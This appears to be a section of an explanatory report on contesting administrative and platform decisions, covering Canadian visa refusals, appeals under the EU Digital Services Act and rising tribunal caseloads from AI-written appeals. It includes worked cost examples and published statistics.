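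In 1,000 cases, the interview tool would save about 380 hours and produce about 90 defective summaries. In everyday use nobody would have removed these beforehand, so caseworkers would have to find them. The surest way is to read the transcript, which uses up much of the time saved. References make checking faster, but only for what the summary includes. They would not help a caseworker notice that a summary had left out the threat that made someone flee.

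Asylum decisions often depend on whether the caseworker believes the applicant, and small inconsistencies can count against her. A summary that changes the order of two events could create an inconsistency. Unlike Farah, the applicant can usually appeal to a tribunal that hears the facts. But to find the cause of the mistake, she would need to know that the caseworker had used a summary and see what was in it.

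### What a challenge costs

Canadian immigration lawyers describe the cost of going to court as "prohibitive" in *Unreasonable Immigration Refusals on the Rise in Canada* (2025). The court fee is only C$50. Most of the expense is the lawyer's fee, which even applicants who win normally cannot recover from the government.

Suppose a lawyer would charge Farah C$4,000, while a new application would cost her C$500, including the fee and better documents. She values the permit at C$20,000. She has a 50 per cent chance of both getting leave and winning in court. If she does, the new officer has a 60 per cent chance of approving her.

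| | New application | Judicial review |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to Farah | C$500 | C$4,050 |
| Chance that she gets the permit | 25% | 50% × 60% = 30% |
| Average value of that chance | C$5,000 | C$6,000 |
| Average gain after costs | C$4,500 | C$1,950 |

Applying again is the better choice for her, although judicial review gives her a slightly higher chance of a permit. Judicial review would be better only if a new application had less than about a 12 per cent chance of success, perhaps because she expected every officer to raise the same objection.

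If officers do spend two minutes on a file, and their time costs C$60 an hour, refusing her cost IRCC about C$2 in labour. Her challenge would cost roughly 2,000 times as much. The comparison leaves out IRCC's offices and systems, but their cost per file would have to be enormous to close the gap.

Farah would also lose by waiting. In January 2022, an Ontario company offered Fouad El Sadek, a stateless Palestinian in Lebanon, a job as a heavy equipment operator. He applied for a work permit that April, and an officer refused him in March 2023. The Federal Court (2025) gave its judgment in January 2025, three years after the job offer. Farah's university would probably not keep her place that long, so a permit she won in court might be worth much less than C$20,000.

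The Federal Court has tried to reduce both costs for students. Under a pilot that began in 2024, a four-page form replaces the usual affidavits and written arguments, and a judge decides without a hearing. The court expected these cases to take about five months instead of the usual 14 to 18. Law360's *Federal Court offers bar, litigants expedited 'no-hearing' judicial review* explains that both sides have to opt in and agree on the facts. The government can therefore keep a case out of the pilot, and a student who needs new evidence cannot use it. The pilot suits Farah if her only complaint is that the officer ignored her study plan.

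When people reapply instead of going to court, IRCC learns less about its mistakes. If Farah's second application succeeds, her first refusal still counts as unchallenged, and IRCC collects a second fee. Her success would not prove that the first officer was wrong, since she may have sent better documents. But IRCC could find out whether the officer was wrong by comparing the two files, without a court ruling.

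A win in court may not end the matter either. Vania Safaie, a teenager from Iran, applied at 16 for a permit to study music at a Canadian high school and was refused twice. She was 17 when the court set aside the second refusal in November 2024. Schmitz (2024), in *IRCC officer failed to come to grips with Iranian girl's application*, reports that Justice Grant ordered a different officer to reconsider her application quickly.

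### The case for faster processing

Slow decisions also harm applicants, including those who are eventually approved and so have no refusal to appeal. New Canadian Media describes a University of Toronto study that compared IRCC's own assessment of its visa sorting system with thousands of Reddit posts by applicants. The applicants described delays that disrupted weddings, pregnancies, job offers and family reunions. In its assessment, IRCC rated such effects as moderate at most and reversible.

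Immigration lawyer Mario Bellissimo called IRCC's use of AI "commendable" in Daily Hive's *Canada is using AI to speed up immigration applications*, because it has shortened processing times and lets officers concentrate on complex cases. IRCC reports that its automated sorting has assessed more than 7 million applications.

Contestability is also much less of a problem when software can only approve applications. If the software wrongly confirms that an applicant qualifies, she has nothing to rebut, and the government bears the consequences. Adé's case and the complaints about Chinook concern refusals.

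Automatic approvals can still affect the applicants who don't get one, because an officer who knows that software clears the easy applications may be suspicious of the rest. IRCC trains officers not to treat a lack of automatic approval as a reason to refuse, but Ziaie Moayyed argues that once the system marks a file as high-risk, officers tend to look for grounds to refuse it. Applicants have no formal way to challenge how the system sorted them, according to Yameena Ansari, another immigration lawyer, and the records they can obtain do not clearly show whether the system played a role.

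Much depends on how the department uses the time it saves. An officer who spends two minutes on each application needs 200 minutes for 100 of them. If software cleared 40, the officer could spend more than three minutes on each of the other 60, or keep to two minutes and decide 40 more. IRCC measured Chinook's success by the number of applications processed, which suggests that it has used at least part of the saved time to decide more cases. It could instead require officers to spend some of that time checking each refusal against the applicant's documents, which would have caught the error in Adé's letter.

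## Content moderation appeals

Farah would need about C$4,000 to take her visa refusal to court. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, a social media user in the EU can challenge a platform's decision for free, first with the platform and then before an independent body. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) explains that the European Commission enforces the Act against the largest platforms, while national authorities supervise smaller ones. The Act removes most of the cost of an appeal, but platforms still hold much of the evidence and decide whether to comply with the independent body's ruling.

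### Three steps

Suppose Tomas sells refurbished phones in Vilnius through an Instagram account. Meta, which owns Instagram, suspends the account under its rules on fraud and scams.

When Meta suspends a user, Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires it to send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts behind the suspension and the rule Meta says the user broke, disclose any use of automation, and explain how the user can challenge the decision.

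Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives a user at least six months to complain to Meta for free about a moderation decision. Meta can use software to handle the complaint, but qualified staff have to supervise the decision.

If Meta rejects a user's complaint, Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets the user go to an out-of-court dispute settlement body, an independent organisation certified by a national regulator. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) counts eleven such bodies and reports that all are free to users, with the platform paying whether it wins or loses. But *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues) mentions a small filing fee at the Hungarian body.

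The largest source of published figures is Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body based in Dublin. Its reviewers look at the post and decide whether the platform followed its own policies, taking human rights into account. This resembles merits review, except that the platform wrote the rules. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms made 99 per cent of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms, not to remove content reported as illegal.

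Tomas also has to find a body that accepts his kind of case. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't handle hacked accounts, copyright or illegal content. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026) opened in September to hear complaints about illegal content. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, received 8,749 cases in 2025 and declared 4,281 inadmissible, about half of those because they fell outside Article 21.

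A dispute body's ruling does not bind the platform, which only has to engage with the process in good faith. If Meta ignores a ruling in a user's favor, the user can still sue.

### Users outside the EU

Outside the EU, most users depend on whatever appeals the platform offers. Meta's users can also apply to the Oversight Board, which the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act* describes as a content moderation "supreme court" that Meta created and funds. The Board selects few cases, usually ones that raise wider questions.

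| Route | Who can use it | Who decides | Cost to the user | Does the platform have to comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal appeal | EU users by right, others if the platform offers it | The platform | None | The decision is its own |
| Dispute body | EU users | An independent organisation | None or a small fee | No |
| Oversight Board | Users of Meta's platforms worldwide | Board members, in cases they select | None | Meta has agreed to follow rulings on individual posts |
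| Court | Anyone with a legal claim | A judge | Court fees and usually a lawyer | Yes |

A seller like Tomas in Brazil could win a ruling that Meta has promised to follow, but the Board would almost certainly not choose his case. He is much more likely to get a ruling in Lithuania, but Meta has not promised to follow it.

The trust that administers the Oversight Board gave Appeals Centre Europe its start-up grant, so money from Meta helped create a body that now rules on Meta's decisions. The centre has still criticised Meta.

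### How many decisions do people contest?

Users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems in the Act's first two years, according to the European Commission. Platforms reversed 30 per cent of them, or almost 50 million. The rate varies by platform. Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, granted 42 per cent of user appeals in the second half of 2025, rejected 48 per cent and classed the rest as duplicates.

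The Commission's announcement does not give the total number of moderation decisions, so it does not show what share users contested. The share would be 16.5 per cent if platforms made 1 billion decisions in those two years, and 1.65 per cent if they made 10 billion.

Reversing 50 million decisions is a substantial correction, and no court could have handled that many cases. But restoring a post costs a platform very little, so platforms can concede appeals without improving their original decisions, as the American health insurers can.

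Far fewer cases reach the independent bodies than go through platforms' internal appeals. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the closed cases. Platforms rejected about 29 million internal appeals in an average half-year, or roughly 16,000 for each of those disputes, though the comparison is crude because the internal figure covers more platforms.

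The number of disputes has grown quickly since then. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) records nearly 10,000 in the Centre's first ten months, and its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) records 43,000 in the year to September 2026. Even with 43,000 disputes, the Centre received only one for about every 1,300 internal appeals that platforms rejected in an average year.

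Many users who lose an internal appeal are probably satisfied with the explanation or don't care enough to continue. Others may not know they can. The centre called dispute bodies "Europe's best-kept-secret", Dawn reported in 2025. Platforms have to tell users about these bodies, but the centre says they don't do it clearly. In August 2025, TikTok told a group of dispute bodies that it expected to improve its notices by the end of the year. It did not reply when they asked about the changes in December.

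### What the dispute bodies found

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* covers its first full year of data. The Centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible, and made 10,285 decisions. It could review the content in 2,907 of these cases, and overturned the platform's decision in 59 per cent of those. The other 7,378, or 72 per cent of the total, were default decisions, made in the user's favour because the platform had not supplied the material needed for a review.

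| What the user challenged | Decisions after reviewing the content | Platform overturned after review | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A post the platform left up | About 2,160 | 63% | About 1,100 |
| The removal of the user's own post | About 590 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| The suspension of the user's account | Fewer than 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |

The 59 per cent figure mostly reflects posts that platforms left up after someone reported them. Where a platform had removed a user's post or suspended an account, the centre overturned the decision in just under half of the cases it reviewed.

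More than 1,000 of the reviewed cases came from three organisations that campaign against hate speech or work on diversity and safety online, so the people bringing disputes were not typical users either. The centre ruled against the platform in 68 per cent of their cases. Without them, its overall rate would have been about 54 per cent. Strong cases are also more likely to get this far, as in the health insurance appeals. Even so, the rate shows that internal appeals leave many mistakes uncorrected.

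In the year to September 2026, the centre's overturn rate after review rose to 74 per cent, based on nearly 5,000 decisions (EconoTimes, *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases*, 2026). The centre found rule breaches in 86 per cent of more than 1,000 cases about suspected scams that platforms had left up. These cases explain only part of the increase, because without them the rate would still be about 71 per cent. Platforms may have made more mistakes, or users and campaign groups may have learned which cases to bring.

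At User Rights, 84.4 per cent of cases concluded in 2025 went against the platform, a figure that appears to include rulings made without access to the content. In disputes where User Rights expected the platform to supply the restricted content, 66 per cent of decisions were based on missing information, and nearly all of those favoured the user. When User Rights did a substantive legal review, it disagreed with the platform in 72.1 per cent of cases. Eder and colleagues, who report these figures, work for User Rights and for Tremau, which sells moderation software and advice, so both employers benefit if the system grows.

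### Winning by default

Suppose Tomas takes his case to Appeals Centre Europe. The centre asks Meta for the last post that led to the suspension. If Meta hasn't sent it within 30 days, the centre may rule for Tomas without seeing it.

This is the usual result for suspended accounts. By March 2026 the centre had received more than 14,000 requests to review suspensions. More than 5,000 were eligible, but it had reviewed fewer than 150. More than 4,600 of the eligible cases involved Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta sent the content in fewer than 100 of them. The centre has since reported some improvement by Meta.

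A default ruling in Tomas's favor gives him little if Meta ignores it. His account stays suspended, and he still doesn't know which post led to the suspension. The ruling contains no finding that his post followed the rules, so it would not help him much in court. Eder and colleagues argue that a well-reasoned ruling can help a user decide whether to sue, which a default ruling cannot do.

He has also lost time. The centre took 65 days on average to reach a decision, and an account that brings in customers may have lost much of its value by then. The centre says it hears every week from users who feel the process has let them down.

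Default rulings don't reliably show whether a suspension was justified. Among the suspensions the centre reviewed, the platform had followed its rules in about two-thirds. If the 5,000 decided by default were similar, roughly 3,300 of them were justified. Meta could reasonably object to restoring all those accounts, some of which may belong to scammers, but it could avoid most of these rulings by sending the centre the posts.

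Meta currently has little reason to send a disputed post for review. Doing so takes work and may lead to a reasoned ruling that Meta was wrong. If Meta withholds the post, it can ignore the resulting ruling. Australia's welfare department had much the same freedom to ignore Carney's ruling on Robodebt.

### Do platforms follow the rulings?

User Rights measures compliance in two ways. One is how often the platform treats the content as the ruling recommends, including when the ruling supports the platform. The other is how often the user gets what she asked for, either through a ruling or because the platform conceded early.

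TikTok's rate was close to 90 per cent on the first measure, and Meta's was about 13 per cent. On the second, users got what they wanted in 69 per cent of cases against TikTok, 53 per cent against LinkedIn and under 7 per cent against Meta. The first measure automatically counts cases the platform wins in its favour, so Meta's rate in the cases it lost is probably below 13 per cent.

The cost condition depends on Tomas's chance of getting his account back, which can be far lower than his chance of a favourable ruling. If the account is worth €3,000 to him, a dispute is worth about €210 on average with a 7 per cent chance of recovering it, and €2,070 with TikTok's 69 per cent. These rates cover all kinds of disputes, so his real chances could be quite different. An hour filling in a form could still be worthwhile at either rate, but he should not close his new account on another site just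 because the ruling went his way.

Appeals Centre Europe cannot give a comparable rate because platforms do not consistently tell it what they do after a ruling. In the more than 1,000 cases from the three organisations, it knew of only a handful of rulings that platforms had implemented. In the others, platforms had rejected the ruling or not responded.

Platforms follow some rulings but not others. A Czech photographer filed a dispute in December 2025 after Facebook removed an artistic nude with the nipples blurred, as Meta's rules required. The centre recommended restoring the photo for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026. The centre also found that a video of a newsreader with an AI-generated voiceover about the war in Ukraine broke TikTok's rules. TikTok had not removed it by mid-April, so a high compliance rate at one dispute body doesn't guarantee the same result at another.

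Platforms can also correct a decision before the dispute body rules. User Rights shares the user's explanation with the platform at the start, and 35.8 per cent of its completed cases ended with the platform reversing its decision at that stage. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2 per cent at another. An early reversal gives the user what she wants without waiting for a ruling on who was right.

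### The platforms' side

Platforms have given several reasons for not sending content. According to Black Belt News Network, a YouTube spokesperson said in 2025 that Appeals Centre Europe lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing user data, and pointed to YouTube's own appeals system. By then the centre had been able to decide only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes.

Privacy is a legitimate concern, since a suspended account may contain private messages or other people's data. YouTube and the centre later completed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube sent its first items. But between October 2025 and September 2026, the centre asked Google, YouTube's owner, for more than 850 pieces of content and received two. The lack of an agreement can't explain most of the shortfall.

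Platforms also say they sometimes cannot find the content. The centre replies that users have supplied all the details it and the platforms agreed were necessary. Eder and colleagues accept that some platforms have trouble tracing a moderation decision through their internal systems. This difficulty helps explain the failure, but it also raises doubts about the internal appeal, because a reviewer who could not find the post could not have checked the suspension properly.

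The centre asks platforms for the last offending post, but some suspensions may not rest on a single post. Most of the accounts in the eligible disputes were banned under the platforms' account policies, which can cover conduct such as running fake accounts. For suspensions based on conduct, platforms would need to send a record of that conduct, but in some cases they have sent only the short biography from the user's profile.

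The centre and some platforms also disagree about what the law covers. Some platforms argue that suspensions for repeatedly sharing content that may break the rules fall outside Article 21. The centre rejects this argument, and it is concerned about YouTube's position that the Act does not cover comments. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, which outside researchers produced, lists eligibility among five problem areas and calls for more legal clarity.

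Platforms can more plausibly cite scale to justify brief reviews of internal appeals than to justify failing to provide disputed content. Spending one minute on each of the 165 million internal appeals would take about 800 full-time reviewers two years, and spending ten minutes on each would take 8,000. But if finding the content for a dispute took 15 minutes, two full-time employees could do it for all 12,400 disputes that were eligible at Appeals Centre Europe in a year.

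Platforms also face people who misuse appeals. A scammer whose account is suspended can appeal for free, just as Tomas can. After a warning, the Act lets platforms stop processing complaints from people who often make plainly unfounded ones. The many inadmissible cases at User Rights are weak evidence of abuse, since users may have misunderstood the rules.

Platforms have another reason to be suspicious of dispute bodies, which is how the bodies earn their money. Sullivan and colleagues argue that the fees reward the number of cases a body handles rather than the quality of its rulings, and call for empirical research on the effects. A default ruling takes less work than a careful review, so a body that charged the same for both would earn more per hour from defaults. But platforms cause most of the defaults by withholding content. The bodies have also complained publicly about defaults,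 which they would have little reason to do if they preferred them.

### Does it matter whether AI wrote the reasons?

The dispute bodies' figures do not distinguish AI-written reasons from templates or text written by staff, so they cannot show whether AI-written reasons discourage appeals or help platforms win them.

Errors by automated moderation are easier to find. Appeals Centre Europe describes satire that automated systems removed. A Slovak organisation, digiQ, also sent it posts attacking Roma people and other groups that automated filters had missed or platforms had not assessed at all. The centre overturned the platform's decision in 84 per cent of the digiQ cases it reviewed. These mistakes were in the decisions themselves, so better-written reasons would not have corrected them.

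Platforms can already give reasons with little effort, even without AI. CEAH, another dispute body, complained that some platforms sent it only brief, standardised or abstract submissions, which left it with a poorer basis for deciding. A language model could expand such a submission into a detailed page about Tomas's account in seconds.

That page would probably influence a dispute body less than it would influence the court in Farah's case, because a dispute body can compare the post with the rule. If Tomas's supposed scam was an ordinary phone advertisement, an eloquent explanation should not change the result. But the body can make this comparison only if the platform sends it the post. The page could also persuade Tomas earlier that he has no case and should not appeal.

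### What regulators have done

The Commission's main action on appeals concerns Meta's internal system, and it opened proceedings in April 2024. In October 2025 it provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram did not let people explain their appeals or attach supporting evidence.

On 30 November 2026, the European Commission accepted commitments from Meta and made them legally binding (*Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Meta has four months to make it easier to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that users will reach the reporting tool in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, and that forms will fill in some details automatically. These changes should make complaining easier, but the commitments concern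 Meta's own systems and do not require Meta to follow outside rulings.

Three days later, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced provisional findings that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements and had not given them adequate tools to report them. If the Commission confirms the findings, it can fine Meta up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The case could affect appeals, although it is not about them. Meta now has a strong reason to remove suspected scams faster, and unless its detection improves, it may suspend more honest sellers like Tomas. Appeals Centre Europe's report to March 2026 shows that it overturned 19 of the 33 removals it reviewed under platforms' fraud rules, and 36 of 45 decisions to leave suspected scams up.

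Regulators have moved more slowly on rulings that platforms ignore. The Commission held a workshop with the largest platforms and national regulators in October 2026, and platforms and dispute bodies are discussing voluntary best practices. The outside study found that the system works but depends on cooperation. The study did not assess whether any platform had broken the law. On 4 December, the Commission also asked the public for evidence on how the Act is working, including its internal appeals and dispute bodies, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

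The Act gives regulators a way to check compliance. Platforms must publish the number of disputes brought against them, the outcomes and the share of rulings they implemented. Regulators can compare these reports with the dispute bodies' own records if those bodies find out what happened after each ruling.

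## AI-written appeals and the cost of deciding them

A language model could write Tomas's appeal as easily as Meta's explanation for suspending him. A writer in Computer Weekly estimated in April 2026 that an AI agent, a language model that can use websites and other software, could have drafted and submitted a council tax appeal for about 12p. AI might restore the balance between the two sides if it makes rebuttal as easy as justification, but writing the appeal is only part of the work of rebuttal, and somebody still has to decide it.

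### What AI makes cheaper

Suppose the former student appeals against her study allowance debt in the same week that Sam appeals against a refusal of disability benefit. Sam has a copy of the specialist's report that the official overlooked, while the student still has to trace her teacher and search for attendance records.

| Task | Student, without AI | Student, with AI | Sam, without AI | Sam, with AI |
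|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the rule, form and deadline | 5 hours | 1 hour | 5 hours | 1 hour |
| Writing the appeal | 8 hours | 1 hour | 8 hours | 1 hour |
| Getting the evidence | 20 hours | 20 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Attending the hearing | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Total | 37 hours | 26 hours | 18 hours | 7 hours |

AI saves Sam and the student 11 hours each, which is 61 per cent of Sam's work and 30 per cent of the student's. It helps most when the person already has the evidence.

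Agents may eventually take over other tasks described in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026), such as assembling documents, tracking deadlines and asking an agency for updates. This would also reduce the strain of an appeal. But an agent that requests the agency's file cannot make the agency send it. It also cannot shorten the wait for a hearing or protect a worker who fears that her manager will cut her shifts if she complains.

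Cheaper writing also makes more appeals worth filing. In the earlier example, a £300 error was too small to justify a £400 appeal, but it would justify a £40 one. Weak claims become worthwhile too. If a dismissed worker has a 5 per cent chance of winning £5,000, her claim is worth £250 on average, so she would file if it cost £40 but not if it cost £400.

She may also misjudge her chances. In his *President's statement* (2026), Adam Hatcher, the judge who heads Australia's workplace tribunal, warns that AI tools can give people unrealistically optimistic predictions. If the worker believes a chatbot's estimate that she has a 60 per cent chance of winning, she will value her claim at £3,000 and may turn down a settlement of £1,000.

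### Where filings have risen, and why

Most of the available figures concern disputes with employers or banks, not automated decisions. They still show what can happen when claims become easier to write.

| Adjudicator | Period | Change in new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal | Three years to June 2026 | Up more than 70% |
| UK employment tribunals, claims by one person | Year to March 2026 | Up 39% |
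| UK employment tribunals, group claims | Year to March 2026 | Down 40% |
| Australian Financial Complaints Authority | January to March 2026 | Up 23% |
| UK Financial Ombudsman Service | October to December 2025 | Down 31% |
| UK welfare tribunal | April to June 2026 | Up 55% |
| UK immigration tribunal | Year to March 2026 | Up 49% |
| UK immigration tribunal | April to June 2026 | Down 21% |

Apart from the first row, each figure is a comparison with the same period a year earlier.

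The best evidence that AI contributed to rising caseloads comes from the Fair Work Commission. Dynamic Business reports that the Commission received little more than 30,000 applications a year until about 2023, then 40,190 in 2023–24 and 44,075 in 2024–25. The Commission's *General Manager statement* (2026) gives 44,039 for the first ten months of 2025–26, a rate of about 52,800 a year. Claims by dismissed workers used to rise and fall with the labour market. Hatcher points out that they stopped doing so at about the time AI tools became popular, and that AI-generated language is now widespread in applications. He infers that AI is the main cause.

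The Commission also gained new powers in this period, but HFW's *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent?* reports Hatcher's observation that the growth came in traditional claims such as unfair dismissal. A survey of 408 applicants, described in HRD's *Fair Work Commission sets new rules for AI use in cases*, found that about 40 per cent had used AI to prepare or manage their case. If the same share held across the 52,800 applications, about 21,000 would have involved AI, roughly the size of the whole increase. AI use in preparing cases could therefore explain all the growth only if almost none of these people would have applied without it, and some surely would have. But the survey may understate AI's effect, because a chatbot may have told others about the Commission without helping with the paperwork, and some applicants may not have admitted using one. AI probably caused a large part of the rise,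 but the survey cannot show that it caused most of it.

The Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) records 50,000 single employment claims in Britain in the year to March 2026, a 39 per cent rise that it does not attribute to AI. Total claims fell because group claims dropped from roughly 73,000 to 44,000. One dispute with a large employer can produce thousands of group claims, so single claims are the better guide to what individuals are doing. *Generative AI in the Employment Tribunal*, by Penningtons Manches Cooper, a law firm that has defended employers against such claims, says that AI has fuelled the growth in people representing themselves "to a considerable extent". The firm sees this in its own cases but has not measured it. New laws that make dismissal claims more attractive start only in January 2027, so they do not explain the increase in single claims.

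The Australian Financial Complaints Authority received more than 30,000 complaints in early 2026. It told Capital Brief that consumers were using AI more and that irrelevant AI-written material was slowing its work (*AI slop is clogging up Australia's financial complaints system*). It did not estimate how many of the extra complaints were due to AI.

Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, has received the same kind of material, even as its caseload shrank. A&O Shearman's *UK FOS Publishes Q3 2025/26 Complaints Data Showing Decline In Case Levels* reports 47,300 new cases in the last quarter of 2025, down from 68,400. Complaints about commission on car loans fell by 14,000 after the regulator paused them and planned a separate compensation scheme. Paid representatives brought 8,400 fewer complaints about unaffordable lending. All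 other cases rose by about 3 per cent. Any effect of AI on the number of complaints was small compared with these two declines.

Claims companies and lawyers used AI to produce replies of more than 200 pages to a six-page provisional decision, as Harris explains in *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints* (2026). These firms can take up to 30 per cent of a customer's compensation. They could write complaints before AI, so their replies are not evidence about people who could not write complaints without it.

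### Welfare and immigration appeals

British welfare appeals have recently risen sharply. The Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) for April to June shows 46,000 new appeals, up from 30,000 a year earlier. The number had been fairly stable from 2022 until September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT came out. Perhaps claimants took that long to start using AI for appeals, or perhaps the benefits department began refusing more people. The increase varied widely, from 48 per cent for universal credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, to 187 per cent for disability living allowance. AI is available to both groups, so it is unlikely to explain most of that difference. Comparing appeals with the number of refusals would help separate the causes, but the tribunal's statistics do not include refusals.

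Some German social courts, which hear welfare disputes, largely blame AI-written claims for a 55 per cent rise in their caseload in 2025, according to Schmitz and colleagues. Some of the submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages.

The number of immigration appeals in Britain seems to depend mostly on how many cases the government decides. The ministry attributes the steep rise between 2023 and 2025 to the Home Office's work on its backlog of old asylum claims. More decisions meant more refusals, and so more appeals. New appeals then fell by 21 per cent in the spring of 2026, when AI tools were better and more common than ever.

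### The adjudicator's share of the work

When both sides can produce text with almost no effort, the adjudicator still has to read it. South Africa's financial ombud used to judge from a paragraph whether a complaint needed investigation. The Citizen's *AI is dumping 150-page complaints on finance ombud's desk* reports that some complaints now run to 150 or 200 pages, and that financial institutions also use AI to reply. At two minutes a page, reading 200 pages takes almost seven hours.

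False citations take even longer to check. In one employment case, the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper checked a document that cited 46 cases. Nine did not exist, and the claimant had misrepresented the other 37. At 15 minutes per case, checking them all would have taken 11.5 hours. In a later written argument, the claimant said his errors were honest and inadvertent, but cited another invented case.

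Suppose a tribunal can decide 1,000 appeals a month and always reaches the right result. At first it receives 1,000 a month, of which 600 deserve to succeed. Then people use AI to file another 500 a month, of which 200 deserve to succeed.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| New appeals each month | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| New appeals that deserve to succeed | 600 | 800 |
| Share that deserve to succeed | 60% | 53% |
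| Appeals decided each month | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong decisions corrected each month | 600 | About 530 |
| Cases waiting after a year | None | 6,000 |

More people with good cases appeal, but the tribunal corrects fewer wrong decisions each month because it spends more of its time on weak appeals. After a year, a new appellant waits six months. If longer documents reduced the tribunal's capacity to 900 appeals a month, it would correct only 480 wrong decisions. If capacity is fixed, additional appeals can change who gets a correction, but they can't increase the number of corrections unless the new cases are stronger than the old ones.

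British welfare appeals already show part of this pattern. Between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026, new appeals rose by 55 per cent, but closed appeals rose by only 9 per cent. About 12,000 claimants won at a hearing in each spring quarter. By June 2026, 129,000 cases were open, and the average case took 37 weeks. Employment tribunals received 14,000 single claims in the spring quarter of 2026 and closed 6,100. At that rate, they would need almost three years to clear the 70,000 already open, even with no new claims. Legal Futures' *Employment Tribunal backlogs hit new highs as receipts rise and disposals fall* puts the average case at 59.6 weeks in April 2026. Employment tribunals were closing fewer cases than the year before, so new filings are not the only reason for the delay.

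A decision-maker can benefit from delay if it keeps the money in the meantime, but more appeals could also improve its decisions. In the earlier example of the agency that sent 100,000 notices, checking every notice became cheaper than defending appeals once about 6,700 notices were appealed. AI could push appeals past that number, which would give the agency a financial reason to check its notices, but only if it paid for the appeals. Even then, a long queue would postpone most of the bill.

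### Who uses AI, and whether it helps them win

Most AI users in the Fair Work Commission survey relied on ChatGPT, and about 60 per cent used a free version. HRD distinguishes "GenAI-assisted" applicants, who check the answers and ask the tool to argue against their own case, from "GenAI-dependent" applicants, who tend to accept confident answers and are more likely to bring weak claims and expect too much money. The difference matters for access to justice because people who know little law have the most to gain from AI and the most trouble checking its answers.

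Felicity Harber appealed against a British tax penalty and gave the tribunal nine earlier decisions that supported her case, all invented by AI. Cattell recounts in *AI at the tax tribunal* (2026) that Harber asked how the tribunal could know that the tax authority's cases were genuine. She did not know that anyone can look up judgments online.

Adjudicators have seen AI help people too. Harris writes that it can make a significant difference for some vulnerable consumers and people with neurodevelopmental conditions. Rosenbaum's *Generative complaints* cites American research that found AI-written text in 18 per cent of complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and suggests AI may be particularly useful to people with less English. According to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*, Hatcher has called it a "win" for access to justice that a dismissed worker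 can use AI to learn within minutes that the Commission exists and that she has 21 days to apply.

It is still unknown whether AI makes an appeal more likely to succeed. *What does the FWC's new AI guidance mean?* (McNamara, 2026) mentions a worker without a lawyer who used AI to build his case and won at the Fair Work Commission. The Next Web's *Australia's workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload* describes a New Zealand tenant who used AI to claim $40,000 over problems including unsafe drinking water and a broken dryer, and was awarded $80. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that claimants' chances had improved in the German social courts.

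At hearings in the spring of 2026, the British welfare tribunal overturned 60 per cent of decisions, the same share as a year earlier. The average case took 37 weeks, so most of the appeals decided that spring were probably filed before the surge. The unchanged rate is therefore weak evidence that the additional appeals are as strong as the old ones.

Even a fall in the overturn rate would not prove that AI harms appellants. In the example above, the share of deserving appeals falls from 60 to 53 per cent because AI brings in people with weaker cases, without hurting anyone's chances. To measure the effect on a given appeal, researchers could offer AI help to a random half of the people who had already decided to appeal, and compare the results.

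### The debate over "agentic flooding"

Chris Schmitz, a doctoral student in Berlin, coined the term "agentic flooding" for these surges. In his paper with Hammond and Chan, it means that AI agents increase the number or complexity of requests to a public service enough to put it under substantial strain. It covers freedom of information requests and planning objections as well as appeals. The Dutch research institute TNO uses "service flooding" for much the same thing in *When AI floods government services* (2026).

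Schmitz and colleagues searched for examples in 12 countries, starting with 2,288 candidate services. They kept 84 cases in which AI could plausibly have made requests easier, demand had changed in a matching way, and an official or reputable outside source had publicly blamed AI for the change. In 87 per cent of the cases, people used AI to produce text with little effort and did the rest themselves, so the term "agentic" fits what the researchers expect better than it fits what they found. Requests had become more complex in 90 per cent of cases and more numerous in 60 per cent.

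The paper says that its data cannot show how much of the increases AI caused, and that some of them began before ChatGPT. But it argues that any other explanation would require many officials in different countries to have independently made the same mistake. These officials read the same news about AI, so their judgments may not have been independent. An agency with a growing backlog may also prefer to blame chatbots rather than its own decisions.

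Schmitz and colleagues do not think that flooding seriously threatens governments' ability to operate. They expect fees, in-person appointments and limits on the number of requests to stop most surges, as such measures have before. They worry more about whom these measures would exclude. Some governments rely on complicated procedures to keep claims down, and set budgets on the assumption that many eligible people will not apply. If AI helps those people apply, some of the surge will be claims for money the agency already owed.

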